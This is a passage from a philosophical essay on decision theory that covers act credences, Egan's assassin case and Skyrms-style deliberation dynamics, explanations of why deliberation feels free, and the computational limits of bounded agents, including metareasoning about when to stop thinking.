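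Hájek finds it odd that the agent should be the one person without a credence about her choice, when she usually has more evidence than anyone else. She may notice a slight leaning towards the red wine that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price agree that she has a special way of knowing what she will do, which is to make up her mind. They think that while she is making up her mind, she cannot also study herself and predict her choice from evidence.

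They are not worried that the agent's credence would vanish when she began to deliberate and return when she finished. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and she has not yet reached a new figure. Anyone who needs time to update will have gaps like this.

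Liu and Price accept that one could call the old figure of 75 per cent the driver's credence, and that disputes about act credences are often partly about words. They also allow an agent to have credences about what she will do if these come from her own tentative deliberation. So if the driver is leaning towards the motorway, she can be fairly confident that she will take it, but she cannot settle the question from her record of the last ten trips. This view is much more plausible than the claim that she has no act credences, and it allows for an account on which they change as she deliberates.

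The philosopher Jim Joyce has such an account, which *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses. Joyce agrees with Spohn that act credences cannot justify a choice, because it is always a fallacy to reason "I will probably do this, so I should". But he thinks they help to explain how people come to act. As an option starts to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her growing confidence may seem like wishful thinking, since she has no new evidence, but Joyce replies that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. If the driver's confidence that she will take the motorway leads her to take it, the confidence is itself evidence that she will.

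If Joyce is right, deciding what to do is a way of making up one's mind what to believe, much as the psychological reading requires. Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about terminology. Joyce counts a belief about what one will do as part of an intention. Ramsey, whom Liu and Price follow here, used "belief" only for states that respond to evidence, and would have said that the driver first forms an intention and then a belief about her action.

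They may be right that the two sides differ in little besides this choice of words, but the psychological reading depends on it. If the driver's belief can go beyond her evidence because she finds the motorway attractive, it behaves much like the intentions that Bratman wanted to distinguish from beliefs, and calling it a belief does not explain the intention away.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that Hájek has refuted most of the arguments against act credences but missed the puzzle that makes people doubt such credences. Suppose someone is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. She is ignoring the evidence if she believes that she will keep this one, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train. The same difficulty arises for wedding vows and decisions to give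 up smoking.

Vavova compares her with a second runner, who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to think of her chances as the second does, because whether she keeps training is up to her. If she treats this as a matter of luck, she may cause her own failure. Vavova does not conclude that the first runner should ignore the figure. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can use that knowledge to arrange support, instead of treating it as a forecast of what she will do.

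Levi's thesis does not solve this puzzle, because he allows people to predict their future choices, and the runner's doubts are mostly about what she will do on cold mornings months from now. A credence of 0.3 also may not prevent her from sincerely resolving to run, if Sinhababu's basketball player can intend to score with a shot she expects to miss. But the player expects to miss because the shot is difficult, while the runner expects to give up. Vavova has found a real difference between these two kinds of doubt, even if that difference does not show that either runner lacks a credence.

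### A choice that depends on act credences

If some decisions depend on act credences, Spohn is wrong that such credences have no use. Andy Egan described such a decision in 2007 as an objection to causal decision theory. In the version in Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), an assassin is aiming a gun at King Alfred. If she kills him, his brother will take the throne and bring about a golden age. If she shoots and misses, Alfred will have her tortured. She comes from a population in which 30 per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble but also tends to give them the nerve to kill. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, and they all miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they all hit.

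| | Lesion (0.3) | No lesion (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −10 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Shooting cannot give her the lesion, so a causal theorist weights the outcomes by her present credence that she has it. Shooting is then worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, and refraining is worth 0.

But her credence that she has the lesion depends on how likely she thinks she is to shoot. At the start, her act credence for shooting is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.28. The lesion accounts for 0.21 of this, so if she became sure that she would shoot, her credence in the lesion would rise to 0.21 ÷ 0.28 = 0.75. Shooting would then be worth 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10 = −5, and she would prefer to refrain. If she became sure that she would refrain, her credence in the lesion would fall to 0.125. Shooting would then be worth 7.5, and she would prefer to shoot.

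If x is her credence that she will shoot, then her credence that she has the lesion is 0.75x + 0.125(1 − x), and the expected value of shooting is 7.5 − 12.5x.

| Act credence for shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 7.5 |
| 0.28 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −5 |

Spohn is right that x does not appear in the formula for expected utility. But x affects the agent's credence that she has the lesion, which does appear in the formula, so x can determine which act is best. The driver would face a milder form of this problem if thousands of other drivers reasoned exactly as she does.

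Levi would probably deny that the assassin faces a proper decision problem, as he does for Newcomb's problem, because the probabilities needed to describe either case imply act credences. If her credence in the lesion is 0.3, and would be 0.75 given that she shoots and 0.125 given that she refrains, then her act credence for shooting must be 0.28. But having to deny that she faces a decision problem is a serious drawback of the thesis. She has to either shoot or refrain, and it is not obvious why she should be unable to have an opinion about her own brain.

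### Deliberation as a search for balance

Egan argued that causal decision theory tells the assassin to shoot, and that she should obviously refrain. Joyce rejects both claims. He thinks causal decision theory tells her to *evaluate* her options by her present beliefs, but not to act on the result until those beliefs include all the available evidence about what her acts would cause. Her current preference for shooting is part of this evidence. She valued shooting at 4 on the assumption that she would probably not shoot. If she expects to act rationally, she can't keep that assumption once she sees that shooting has the highest value.

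She should therefore recalculate. Joyce uses a model that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1990, in which deliberation consists of repeated updating.

1. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option from her present credences.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by her act credence for the option. The average measures how good her situation is as things stand.
3. She raises her act credence for any option that is better than the average, and lowers it for any that is worse.
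4. She revises her other credences to fit, and starts again.

In one version of the third step, the assassin multiplies each act credence by the option's utility and divides by the average utility. This requires positive utilities, so we add 20 to all of hers. Shooting is then worth 24 and refraining 20, and the average is 0.28 × 24 + 0.72 × 20 = 21.12. Her act credence for shooting rises to 0.28 × 24 ÷ 21.12, or about 0.32. On the original scale, this lowers the value of shooting from 4 to about 3.5. The next round raises her act credence to about 0.35 and lowers the value of shooting to about 3.1. Her act credence keeps rising in ever smaller steps towards 0.6, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0 and she has no reason to change it. If she started above 0.6, shooting would be worth less than refraining, and her act credence would fall towards the same point.

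The figure of 0.6 depends on which of her other beliefs she keeps fixed. The calculation above assumed that shooting is always equally strong evidence of the lesion. To reach the balance on this assumption, she must conclude that she would have a 30 per cent chance of shooting even without the lesion, although only 10 per cent of people without it shoot. She could instead keep the population's figures of 70 and 10 per cent, and change how strongly she takes shooting to indicate the lesion. Both acts are still worth 0 when her credence in the lesion is 0.5, but her credence that she will shoot is now 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. With this second method, that credence always stays between 0.1 and 0.7, so she cannot become certain of what she will do. Joyce prefers this method for the assassin, but says he has no principled argument against the first.

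### Whether a balance is a decision

An obvious objection is that an act credence of 0.6 does not determine what the assassin should do. According to Hájek, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius treats the credences at the end of deliberation as a "mixed decision", but the assassin still has to either shoot or not.

She could use a random device that gives a 60 per cent chance of shooting. Joyce explains that this does not help, because the device's result is unrelated to the lesion. If choosing to use the device is also no evidence about her brain, her credence in the lesion stays at its initial 0.3. Shooting is then worth 4, which is more than she can expect from using the device. She might also be able to ignore its result.

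Joyce answers that she may do either. At the balance, both acts have the same expected utility, so she has to pick one without judging it better, as a shopper picks from a row of soup cans. At this point he treats the 0.6 as a measure of how strongly her motives favour shooting after she has taken everything into account, and no longer as a straightforward prediction. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also applies Skyrms's model to the case and likewise concludes that it is not a counterexample to causal decision theory.

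This will not satisfy people who share Egan's intuition that she should refrain, but refraining does not protect her from regret. Once she is sure she will refrain, she will think shooting would be better by 7.5, whereas if she is sure she will shoot, she will think refraining would be better by only 5. The evidential rule agrees with Egan because it assigns shooting a value of −5 from the start, but it also implies that people should give up smoking when they are certain it does no harm.

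The assassin's tie is harder to break than the driver's. Suppose shooting becomes better by 1, making it worth 11 without the lesion and −9 with it. The assassin then becomes more inclined to shoot, which makes her more confident that she has the lesion. On the first method, she settles at an act credence of 0.68, where the two acts are again equally good. Her deliberation creates the tie and restores it after any small improvement, so picking is not confined to rare coincidences.

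Picking an option does not solve her problem either. If she picks shooting and notices that she has, her credence that she will shoot jumps towards 1, and shooting is worth −5 again. If she kept updating, she would return to the balance without having acted. To act, she has to treat the question as closed even though her latest beliefs give her a reason to reopen it. Bratman thought this was what intentions were for.

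## Why deliberation feels like free choice

For the driver whose credence in a jam is 0.3, the motorway is already the better road, by 70 to 60, even if she hasn't worked this out. If determinism is true, the road she will take is also already fixed, though it may not be the better one. Yet both roads seem open to her until she decides.

The feeling of free choice can seem like evidence that deciding involves more than beliefs and values, because these seem to leave a question that only the person deciding can settle. Anyone who thinks deciding involves nothing more needs another explanation of why the options seem open.

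### Not knowing one's own conclusion

The simplest explanation is that she does not yet know what she will conclude. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that some such ignorance is unavoidable, even for agents whose reasoning is deterministic. He treats agents as programs that take a description of a problem and either answer yes or no or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Predicting a decision includes predicting whether the agent will reach one, so no program can predict every agent's decision on every problem.

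Real agents cannot deliberate forever, so Lloyd's second argument gives them a deadline. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight, and in the same way an agent's silence at the deadline counts as "no". Suppose we number all the agents that work within the deadline, and all the problems they might face. The first three might answer like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
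|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | no | yes |

Suppose a method could predict any entry in the full table and always finish within the deadline. We could use it to build a contrarian agent that predicts agent 1's answer to problem 1 and gives the opposite, does the same for agent 2 on problem 2, and so on down the diagonal. Its answers begin "no, yes, no". The contrarian finishes within the deadline, so it must be in the table. But it disagrees with every agent in the table about at least one problem, so it cannot be in the table. If it were agent 7, for example, it would have to predict its own answer to problem 7 and give the opposite. This is impossible, so no such method exists. A general method of prediction can exist, but it must sometimes take longer than the agent takes to decide.

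Lloyd concludes that an agent cannot know her decision beforehand without simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. This goes further than his proof, which is about methods that work for every agent and every problem. A particular choice may have a shortcut. For example, if a program examines a million chess positions and then answers "yes" whatever it has found, anyone who reads the last line of its code can predict the answer immediately.

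Lloyd himself says that only some decisions have to be unpredictable, and gives an example of a predictable one. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would. She could remember his previous lunches, as presumably he could too, so she did not have to simulate his reasoning. His choice felt free although it was easy to predict, so the feeling cannot depend on unpredictability.

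The feeling of free choice might depend only on not having finished deciding. The driver is in this position until she compares 70 with 60, like a chess player who has a winning move but hasn't seen it. But ignorance alone is not enough to produce the feeling, because the driver also doesn't know whether she will sneeze on the way to the city, and she doesn't feel that this is up to her.

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes another limit on prediction, which arises when the agent can react to the prediction. In the example, a machine predicts people's next acts with 99 per cent accuracy. Bob is a rebel: if he learns that someone thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the figure is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he can't see its predictions. But if it has to predict what he will do after reading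 its prediction, any answer it gives will be wrong, however much information it has about him.

Bob is a human version of Lloyd's contrarian. If Bob sees the machine's prediction and always does the opposite, the machine cannot always predict correctly. Askell thinks we may have to give up the claim that it always does, but that this need not concern us much, because the machine fails only where its prediction affects the act. A researcher who hid her prediction from Bob could still be right about him. A lamp wired to light up whenever the machine's display predicts "off" would defeat the machine too, so being unpredictable in this way has little to do with freedom.

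### Leaving out the causes

When the driver compares the two roads, she asks what would happen if she took each one, not what would cause her to take it. Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, bases his account of free will on this difference. He holds that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. If causal relations are derived from probabilities, it follows that those acts have no causes in her model of the decision.

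An observer could draw the causes of the driver's journey as arrows. One would run from the radio report to her belief about the traffic, others from her beliefs and desires to her choice of road, and another from her choice to her arrival time. The driver's own model has the same arrows except those that point to her choice. Spohn calls her acts "causal blind spots" of the driver's perspective.

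Immanuel Kant reconciled freedom with determinism by placing them in two different worlds. Spohn thinks Kant was right to look for a radical solution, but that this one is absurd because there is only one world. He proposes two perspectives on the same world instead. From the perspective of the driver, who is asking what to do, her choice has no causes, but from that of an observer asking what she will do, it has causes and may be fully determined.

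One objection is that the driver's diagram is merely incomplete, because the observer's contains everything in it and more. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn accepts that the observer can fill in the gaps but denies that this makes the observer's perspective primary. He argues that psychologists need the agent's perspective, because they explain behaviour partly by comparing it with how people ought to reason. In his view, even a demon that knew every physical fact would have to ask what it ought to do before it could understand what people mean when they discuss their reasons. This may well be true, but it shows only that psychology needs norms, not that the driver's choice lacks causes in any sense beyond her having left them out of her diagram.

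A deliberator can leave the causes of her choice out of her calculation without believing that there are none. When causal decision theorists tell the assassin who may have a brain lesion to assign shooting a value of 4, they are telling her to ignore the lesion's influence on her choice in the calculation. She can do this and still believe that the lesion is influencing her.

Schwarz uses an example to explain why it makes sense to reason this way. Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, which he isn't. It would be silly to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. Instead, we evaluate his options as if each were an intervention from outside, which changes what comes later but not what came before.

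Deliberation can require someone who believes in determinism to consider a situation she believes is impossible. Suppose that Jocasta believes the universe obeys a certain set of deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants to tell the truth, so she should say yes. Given her actual past, the laws lead to "yes", so saying "no" would have required a violation of the laws or a different past. If the laws would have been violated, "no" would have been true, and she has no reason to prefer "yes". If the past would have been different, the same problem arises when the question is about a past event that would not have happened if she had said no. To get the sensible result, she has to keep both the laws and the past fixed and change only her answer.

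Schwarz uses his robot, which chooses among internal commands, to suggest why agents might nevertheless think like this. Its designer might give it no information about what causes its commands, because if the robot believed that one command went with a more pleasant past, it might choose that command for the sake of the past, which it cannot change. Without beliefs about what causes its commands, the robot would represent them as neither determined nor random. Schwarz concludes that people, too, are implicitly committed to a libertarian picture of their own choices, a picture he considers a useful fiction.

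His account explains well why people who are convinced of determinism still feel that their options are open. The feeling comes from how they evaluate options, not from their opinions about physics. But "libertarian" seems too strong a word, because a robot that has no information about the causes of its commands doesn't necessarily believe that they have none. Treating acts as interventions also can't fully explain the feeling. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theorists count their choice as evidence about what is already in the box, but presumably they also feel that they could take either one box or both.

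### Options in a search

Whichever decision theory an agent follows, she has to consider acts that she will not perform. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that this is why deliberation feels like free choice, and starts from simple planning programs. Suppose a program searches for a path through a maze. It lists the squares it could get to from the entrance, then the squares it could get to from those, until the list includes the exit. It marks all these squares as reachable without going to any of them. A square is reachable because some series of moves leads there, but the program has to treat the moves themselves as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search.

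Similarly, the driver can be in the city by six because she can take the motorway, and her ability to take the motorway is where her planning starts. Her deliberation might then run as follows:

1. If I take the motorway, I can expect 70.
2. If I take the back road, I can expect 60.
3. 70 is more than 60, so I will take the motorway.

Even if this process was always going to end with the motorway, it had to include the second step. The comparison makes the motorway her choice, and until she has made the comparison, she does not know which of the two suppositions will turn out true.

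On Yudkowsky's view, "I could take the back road" means that the driver would take it if she wanted to. In this sense, someone standing on a cliff could jump off, even if nothing would ever make him want to and it is therefore physically impossible that he will. In "I could have a heart attack at any time", "could" means instead that a heart attack has some probability. This difference explains why the driver feels free to take the back road but not to sneeze. It also suggests that determinism seems threatening because people hear that only one future is possible and take this to mean that all their options but one are dead ends, like squares from which the program has proved that it cannot reach the exit.

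The computer scientist John McCarthy had a similar theory. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) divides a decision into a stage that works out the available acts and their consequences, and a stage that selects the act with the best consequences. Both stages can be deterministic, although the first describes several possible futures. McCarthy argues that people feel free because they can observe in themselves the stage at which they have identified their options.

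He does not think this depends on behaviour alone. One program for noughts and crosses might look ahead to the consequences of each move, while another looks up every position in a table and makes exactly the same moves. Only the first considers alternatives. This fits the experience of driving, since someone who takes the motorway out of habit may not notice that she had a choice.

McCarthy doubts that most animals compare consequences and proposes a test for apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right to release a prize, which bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape trained on 32 of them and then succeeded with the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go.

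A chess program also compares the consequences of its moves, but that is no reason to think it feels anything. Yudkowsky and McCarthy explain why an agent would represent several acts as available, but not why doing so would feel like anything. Lloyd thinks computer operating systems could meet his conditions for attributing free will to themselves, but that this would not make them conscious.

Yudkowsky's approach also helps explain why choosing seems to add something to a person's motives. In *The Ultimate Source*, he imagines someone who runs into a burning orphanage to rescue a child. Looking back, she thinks that sympathy did not force her to go in, because she would have stayed out if she had been needed next door to prevent a nuclear war. She can say something similar about each of her other motives. She may then conclude that none of them determined her decision, so her will must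 have. But even if no single motive would have been decisive in every situation, all of them together may have been decisive in this one.

This explanation of a common mistake is convincing, and it weakens the argument, based on how choosing feels, that decisions require an act of choice in addition to beliefs and values. It does not answer Holton's argument, which rests mainly on how hard it is to judge which option is best, and it does not remove the need to break ties.

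### Open as far as the agent can tell

Several philosophers have argued that anyone who deliberates must believe her choice is not yet determined. According to Richard Taylor, she has to regard the choice as up to her, which she could not do if she thought earlier conditions beyond her control would settle it. Peter van Inwagen concludes that people who reject free will contradict themselves whenever they act deliberately.

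In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) argues that deliberation requires much less. On his account, an agent regards an act as open if she presumes that she would perform it if and only if she chose to, and that nothing she believes settles whether she will perform it.

The second condition is necessary because of cases like Nadia's. She is in an ice cream shop and could have chocolate if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste, it gives her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it, so chocolate is not an open option for her.

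Nadia still has 32 other flavours to consider. Suppose she believes an astrologer who told her that the stars have already ruled out her choosing one of these, without saying which. If deliberating required her to believe that every flavour was still undetermined, she could not deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. Nadia is hungry, she will get whatever she chooses, and thinking about the flavours is the best way to find one she likes. A determinist is in much the same position. She believes that something has already settled which flavour she will choose, but she doesn't believe of any particular flavour that she will choose it or that she won't.

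An example of van Inwagen's seems to count against this. A man is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. It seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, so it may seem that Nadia can't deliberate about flavours either. Kapitan can answer that the man does not believe he would leave by the left-hand door if he chose to, since it may be locked. He can only deliberate about which door to try. Nadia doesn't doubt that she would get whichever flavour she chose.

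The agent may also be wrong about what her beliefs settle. In Kapitan's example, Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By 2.44 he has forgotten and starts wondering whether to play golf instead. His decision and the belief that came with it are still in his memory, since he would readily accept a reminder from his secretary. But he overlooks them, so both options seem open to him.

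If openness depends on what an agent doesn't know, an agent who knew everything would have no open options. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker uses this to argue that no being could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, but an omniscient agent would be certain of all her future acts from the laws of nature and the state of her brain, so she would have nothing to deliberate about. Baker allows that people can know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Deliberation is ruled out by certainty that does not depend on deciding. Mere confidence does not rule it out, since someone who expects to miss a deadline can still hope that thinking about her reasons will help her meet it.

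David Hunt had objected that arguments of this kind confuse what will happen with what must happen. Baker replies that for an omniscient, perfectly rational driver the two coincide. If she is certain that she will take the motorway, no evidence could rationally change her mind, because she knows that any contrary evidence would be misleading. She also couldn't decide to take the back road while certain that she won't, because that would be incoherent, and a perfectly rational mind cannot be incoherent. Since she would take the back road only if she decided to, taking it is not in her power.

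One could reject the last part of this argument by saying, as Hájek does about ordinary agents, that being certain not to do something is different from being unable to do it. But even if she could take the back road, she would have no question left to answer. She might try to ignore what she knows while she deliberates, as a teacher marking essays ignores her students' taste in music, though their taste has no bearing on the marks. Baker mainly argues against the theory that a person ought to do whatever an omniscient, perfectly rational version of her would do or advise. The agent cannot use that theory to decide which facts to ignore, because the theory is supposed to explain which facts are relevant.

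Decision theory's ideal agent knows less than this, but she would still see immediately that the motorway was best. If she also knew that she always acts on her credences and utilities, she would know that she was going to take it. Both roads would seem open to her only if they were tied. When a bounded agent has to work out which option is best, more than one seems open to her until she has done so.

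### Incompatibilist objections

Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true, can accept most of these explanations, because explaining why several options seem open does not show that they are open. Van Inwagen argues that nobody can do anything about the distant past or the laws of nature. If the past and the laws together lead the driver to take the motorway, it seems she could not have done anything else. She would have taken the back road if she had wanted to, but the past and the laws also ensured that she would not want to. Nadia's case helps the incompatibilist, because it shows that someone can be sure she would do something if she chose to, and still not think she can choose it.

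They can also question how much Kapitan has shown about what deliberators believe. He points out that many determinists deliberate and say they don't think their choices are undetermined. But people can be wrong about their own assumptions, and Schwarz, who is not a libertarian, believes we implicitly assume that our choices are undetermined. Kapitan admits that the dispute may come down to conflicting intuitions, which only experimental psychology could settle.

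Ginet describes a different part of the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, he thinks basic actions have an "actish phenomenal quality", meaning that it seems to the agent as if she is directly producing them. This feeling is more than uncertainty about which act she will perform, and none of the four explanations accounts for it. But it is weak evidence for Ginet's further view that a free act must have no cause, because an act could seem this way to someone who was merely unaware of its causes, as his own comparison with the balloon illustrates.

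Indeterminism would not obviously make the driver freer. If a random event in her brain selected the road, she would have no more control over the choice than over a coin toss. Libertarians therefore need to explain how a choice can be neither determined nor random, and Schwarz is not convinced that any of them has succeeded. Lloyd's results do not favour compatibilists or incompatibilists. He suggests that compatibilists can regard an agent's ignorance of what she will decide as a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can regard it as the source of an illusion.

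Even if the driver is free to act on her desires, she may not be free to have different ones. Spohn treats this as a separate problem. He answers that people can foresee how their desires will change and encourage or resist it, as when someone cultivates a taste for good wine or avoids an addiction. He regards how far to praise or blame people for what they do as a moral question, which no discovery about the causes of their choices could settle by itself.

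## How limited agents approximate the best act

Many decisions are much harder to calculate than the driver's, so a bounded agent often has to act before she has finished comparing her options. Something must therefore also determine how much she calculates.

### Why the ideal is out of reach

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The factors are 181 and 457, which follows from facts about arithmetic that most adults know. Saying those two numbers would win a person the money, so it is clearly her best act, but hardly anyone could do it. Slight doubts about arithmetic do not excuse her failure. If she is more than 99 per cent sure of each of two claims, she should be more than 98 per cent sure of anything that follows from them, because the chance that at least one is false is below 2 per cent.

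More time would not always help. Suppose an engineer wants to give a robot credences and utilities for every combination of 50 logically independent propositions, such as "it is warm outside" and "the window is open". Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The probability of a combination generally can't be calculated from the probabilities of its parts, because propositions can be correlated. For example, warm weather makes an open window more likely. Without further assumptions, the robot therefore needs a separate credence and utility for each world, or more than two quadrillion numbers, and it would have to revise a large share of them every time it looked outside. A person would need even more, because people have opinions about far more than 50 things.

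Simplifying assumptions can shrink the problem. If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, about a million utilities are enough, and if the value of each combination is also the sum of the values of its parts, 40 are enough. Credences are harder to simplify. An open window is evidence that there are people in the street, since warm weather makes both more likely. But once the robot knows whether it is warm, the window may be no further evidence about the street. In that case, five probabilities determine the robot's credences about all three propositions, instead of seven, and the difference grows quickly with more propositions. Engineers often also assume that the next state of the world depends only on the present one. Even then, exact calculation is usually too slow, so they accept approximate answers and let the robot look only a few steps ahead.

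There is probably no cleverer method that removes the difficulty. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the case's description. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no questions. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked that quickly. PP includes questions such as whether more than half of all possible inputs make a given logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe that P is different from both NP and PP, but nobody has proved it. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) works out what follows for decisions if they are right.

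A driver might have to choose between two roads after hearing a traffic broadcast, which a computer generates by running a complicated program on the state of the road and some random digits. The driver knows the program, but to apply Bayes' rule she also has to know how often it would produce that broadcast with a jam and without one. Liu constructs programs, with only two possible broadcasts, for which the better road depends on whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. A fast method that always found the better road would therefore also solve every problem in PP quickly. So if P is not equal to PP, no such method exists, unless one road is best in every state and the driver can ignore the broadcast.

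Settling for a nearly best act does not help if the driver wants a guarantee. The back road is worth 60 and the motorway at most 100, so if she ignores the radio and always takes the back road, she gets at least 60 per cent of the expected utility of the better option. Liu proves that if P is not equal to NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even slightly more than this after every broadcast from every possible station. The theorem requires positive utilities, so let a jammed motorway be worth 1 instead of 0.

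These results apply to methods that must work in every possible case, and real traffic reports are much easier to interpret. Liu also shows that a fast method exists if the station has a limited number of possible broadcasts and the driver only needs to be very likely to do nearly as well as possible on average. The driver can simulate the station many times and count how often each broadcast accompanies a jam.

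### Learning something by thinking

Suppose the person who was offered £100 has half an hour instead of ten seconds. She tries the prime numbers in order and finds that the forty-second, 181, divides 82,717 exactly. Her credence that 181 is a factor rises to 1, although she has observed nothing except her own working.

A chess player who finally sees a winning move has learned something that Bayes' rule does not cover. A coherent agent is already certain of every truth of arithmetic, so learning one cannot change its credence in anything else. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities *dynamic* if they change through thought alone.

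One can describe thinking as Bayesian updating by treating a calculation as a measuring instrument. Before she divides, the person can be unsure what result she will get, as she can be unsure what a thermometer will show, and she can update when she sees it. But this requires her to give some probability to logical impossibilities, such as 181 dividing 82,717 with a remainder. Her credences are then incoherent by the usual standard, so she needs a different one. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*. Roughly, an agent meets this standard if no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits by betting against the agent's changing credences while risking only a limited sum.

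What people conclude also depends on how many steps of reasoning they can carry out. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) shows this with an auction. Two people submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Each has a private estimate, and the object is worth the sum of the two estimates. Winning is partly bad news because it suggests that the other bidder had a low estimate. To account for this before bidding, a bidder has to reason from an imagined win to the other's bid, and from that bid to the other's estimate.

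Ellis and Spiegler describe a bidder who can take two steps of inference from what she knows, but none from what she only supposes. She calculates her chance of winning correctly, but doesn't consider what winning would imply about her rival's estimate, and so may pay too much. If she can see her rival's bid, as in an open auction, the same two steps are enough to get everything right. This fits experiments in which people bid more sensibly in open auctions than in sealed ones. Ellis and Spiegler also find that longer chains of inference can make a bounded agent's beliefs less accurate.

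### When to stop thinking

Simon proposed that people set an *aspiration level*, consider options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it, rather than look for the best option. The level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are rare. He later called this *satisficing*. Someone who rents a flat this way does not need to compare all the flats in the city, or even know how many there are.

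We can calculate how high her aspiration level should be. Suppose a flat is equally likely to have any value to her from 0 to 100, and the time and trouble of each viewing reduce her utility by 2. If the best flat so far is worth t, another viewing would improve on it by an average of (100 − t)² ÷ 200. This equals 2 when t is 80, so she should take the first flat worth at least 80. Satisficing at this level maximises expected utility once the time and trouble of searching are included. But the calculation requires knowing how the values of flats are distributed, and Simon wanted a procedure for people who lack such knowledge. Satisficing can therefore be either an alternative to maximising expected utility or an easy way of doing it.

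Good included the time and effort of thinking within the standard theory. He called ordinary maximisation of expected utility type I rationality, and maximisation that also takes this time and effort into account type II rationality. An ideal agent does not need this distinction because she already has the answer without calculating.

For a bounded agent, calculating can be worth the cost. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning, for artificial agents. They treated each step of thinking as an act with costs and benefits of its own. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, explain that on this theory thinking is beneficial when it leads to better choices, and costly when it uses up resources the agent will need later. The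 value of a computation is

(expected value of the best option after thinking) − (value of the best option now) − (cost of thinking).

Suppose the driver could spend a minute going over what she remembers about roadworks and football matches, and her conclusion would be as reliable as the radio report in the earlier example. Her credence in a jam is 0.3, so if she doesn't think further, she should take the motorway, which is worth 70.

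| Conclusion | Probability | New credence in a jam | Value of motorway | Value of best road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a jam" | 0.31 | 0.77 | 22.6 | 60 |
| "It's clear" | 0.69 | 0.09 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

If she makes this check, she can expect 0.31 × 60 + 0.69 × 91.3 = 81.6. This improves her expected result by 11.6, so she should make the check if the time and effort it takes would lower her result by less than that. No check could improve her expected result by more than 18, because even knowing for certain whether there was a jam would raise it only to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. A driver who starts with a credence of 0.05 in a jam would stay on the motorway whatever he concluded from the same check, so it is worth nothing to him and he should not make it even if it took only a moment.

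An agent that values computations one at a time can stop thinking too early. Suppose the driver's first check suggests a jam, and she can make further independent checks that are equally reliable. If the second suggested a clear road, her credence in a jam would fall to 0.43 and the motorway would be worth 57. She would still take the back road, so the second check alone is worth nothing. But if a second and a third check both suggested a clear road, the motorway would be worth about 86. There is a 21 per cent chance of this, so the two checks together are worth about 5.5, before subtracting for the time and effort they take. To work this out, she has to compare plans that can include several checks, which is harder than comparing roads.

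### The regress, and the best program for a machine

Calculating that the check is worth 11.6 takes longer than comparing the two roads. If the driver should first have worked out whether that calculation was worth making, then presumably she should also have worked out whether doing so was worthwhile, and so on without end, so she would never set off.

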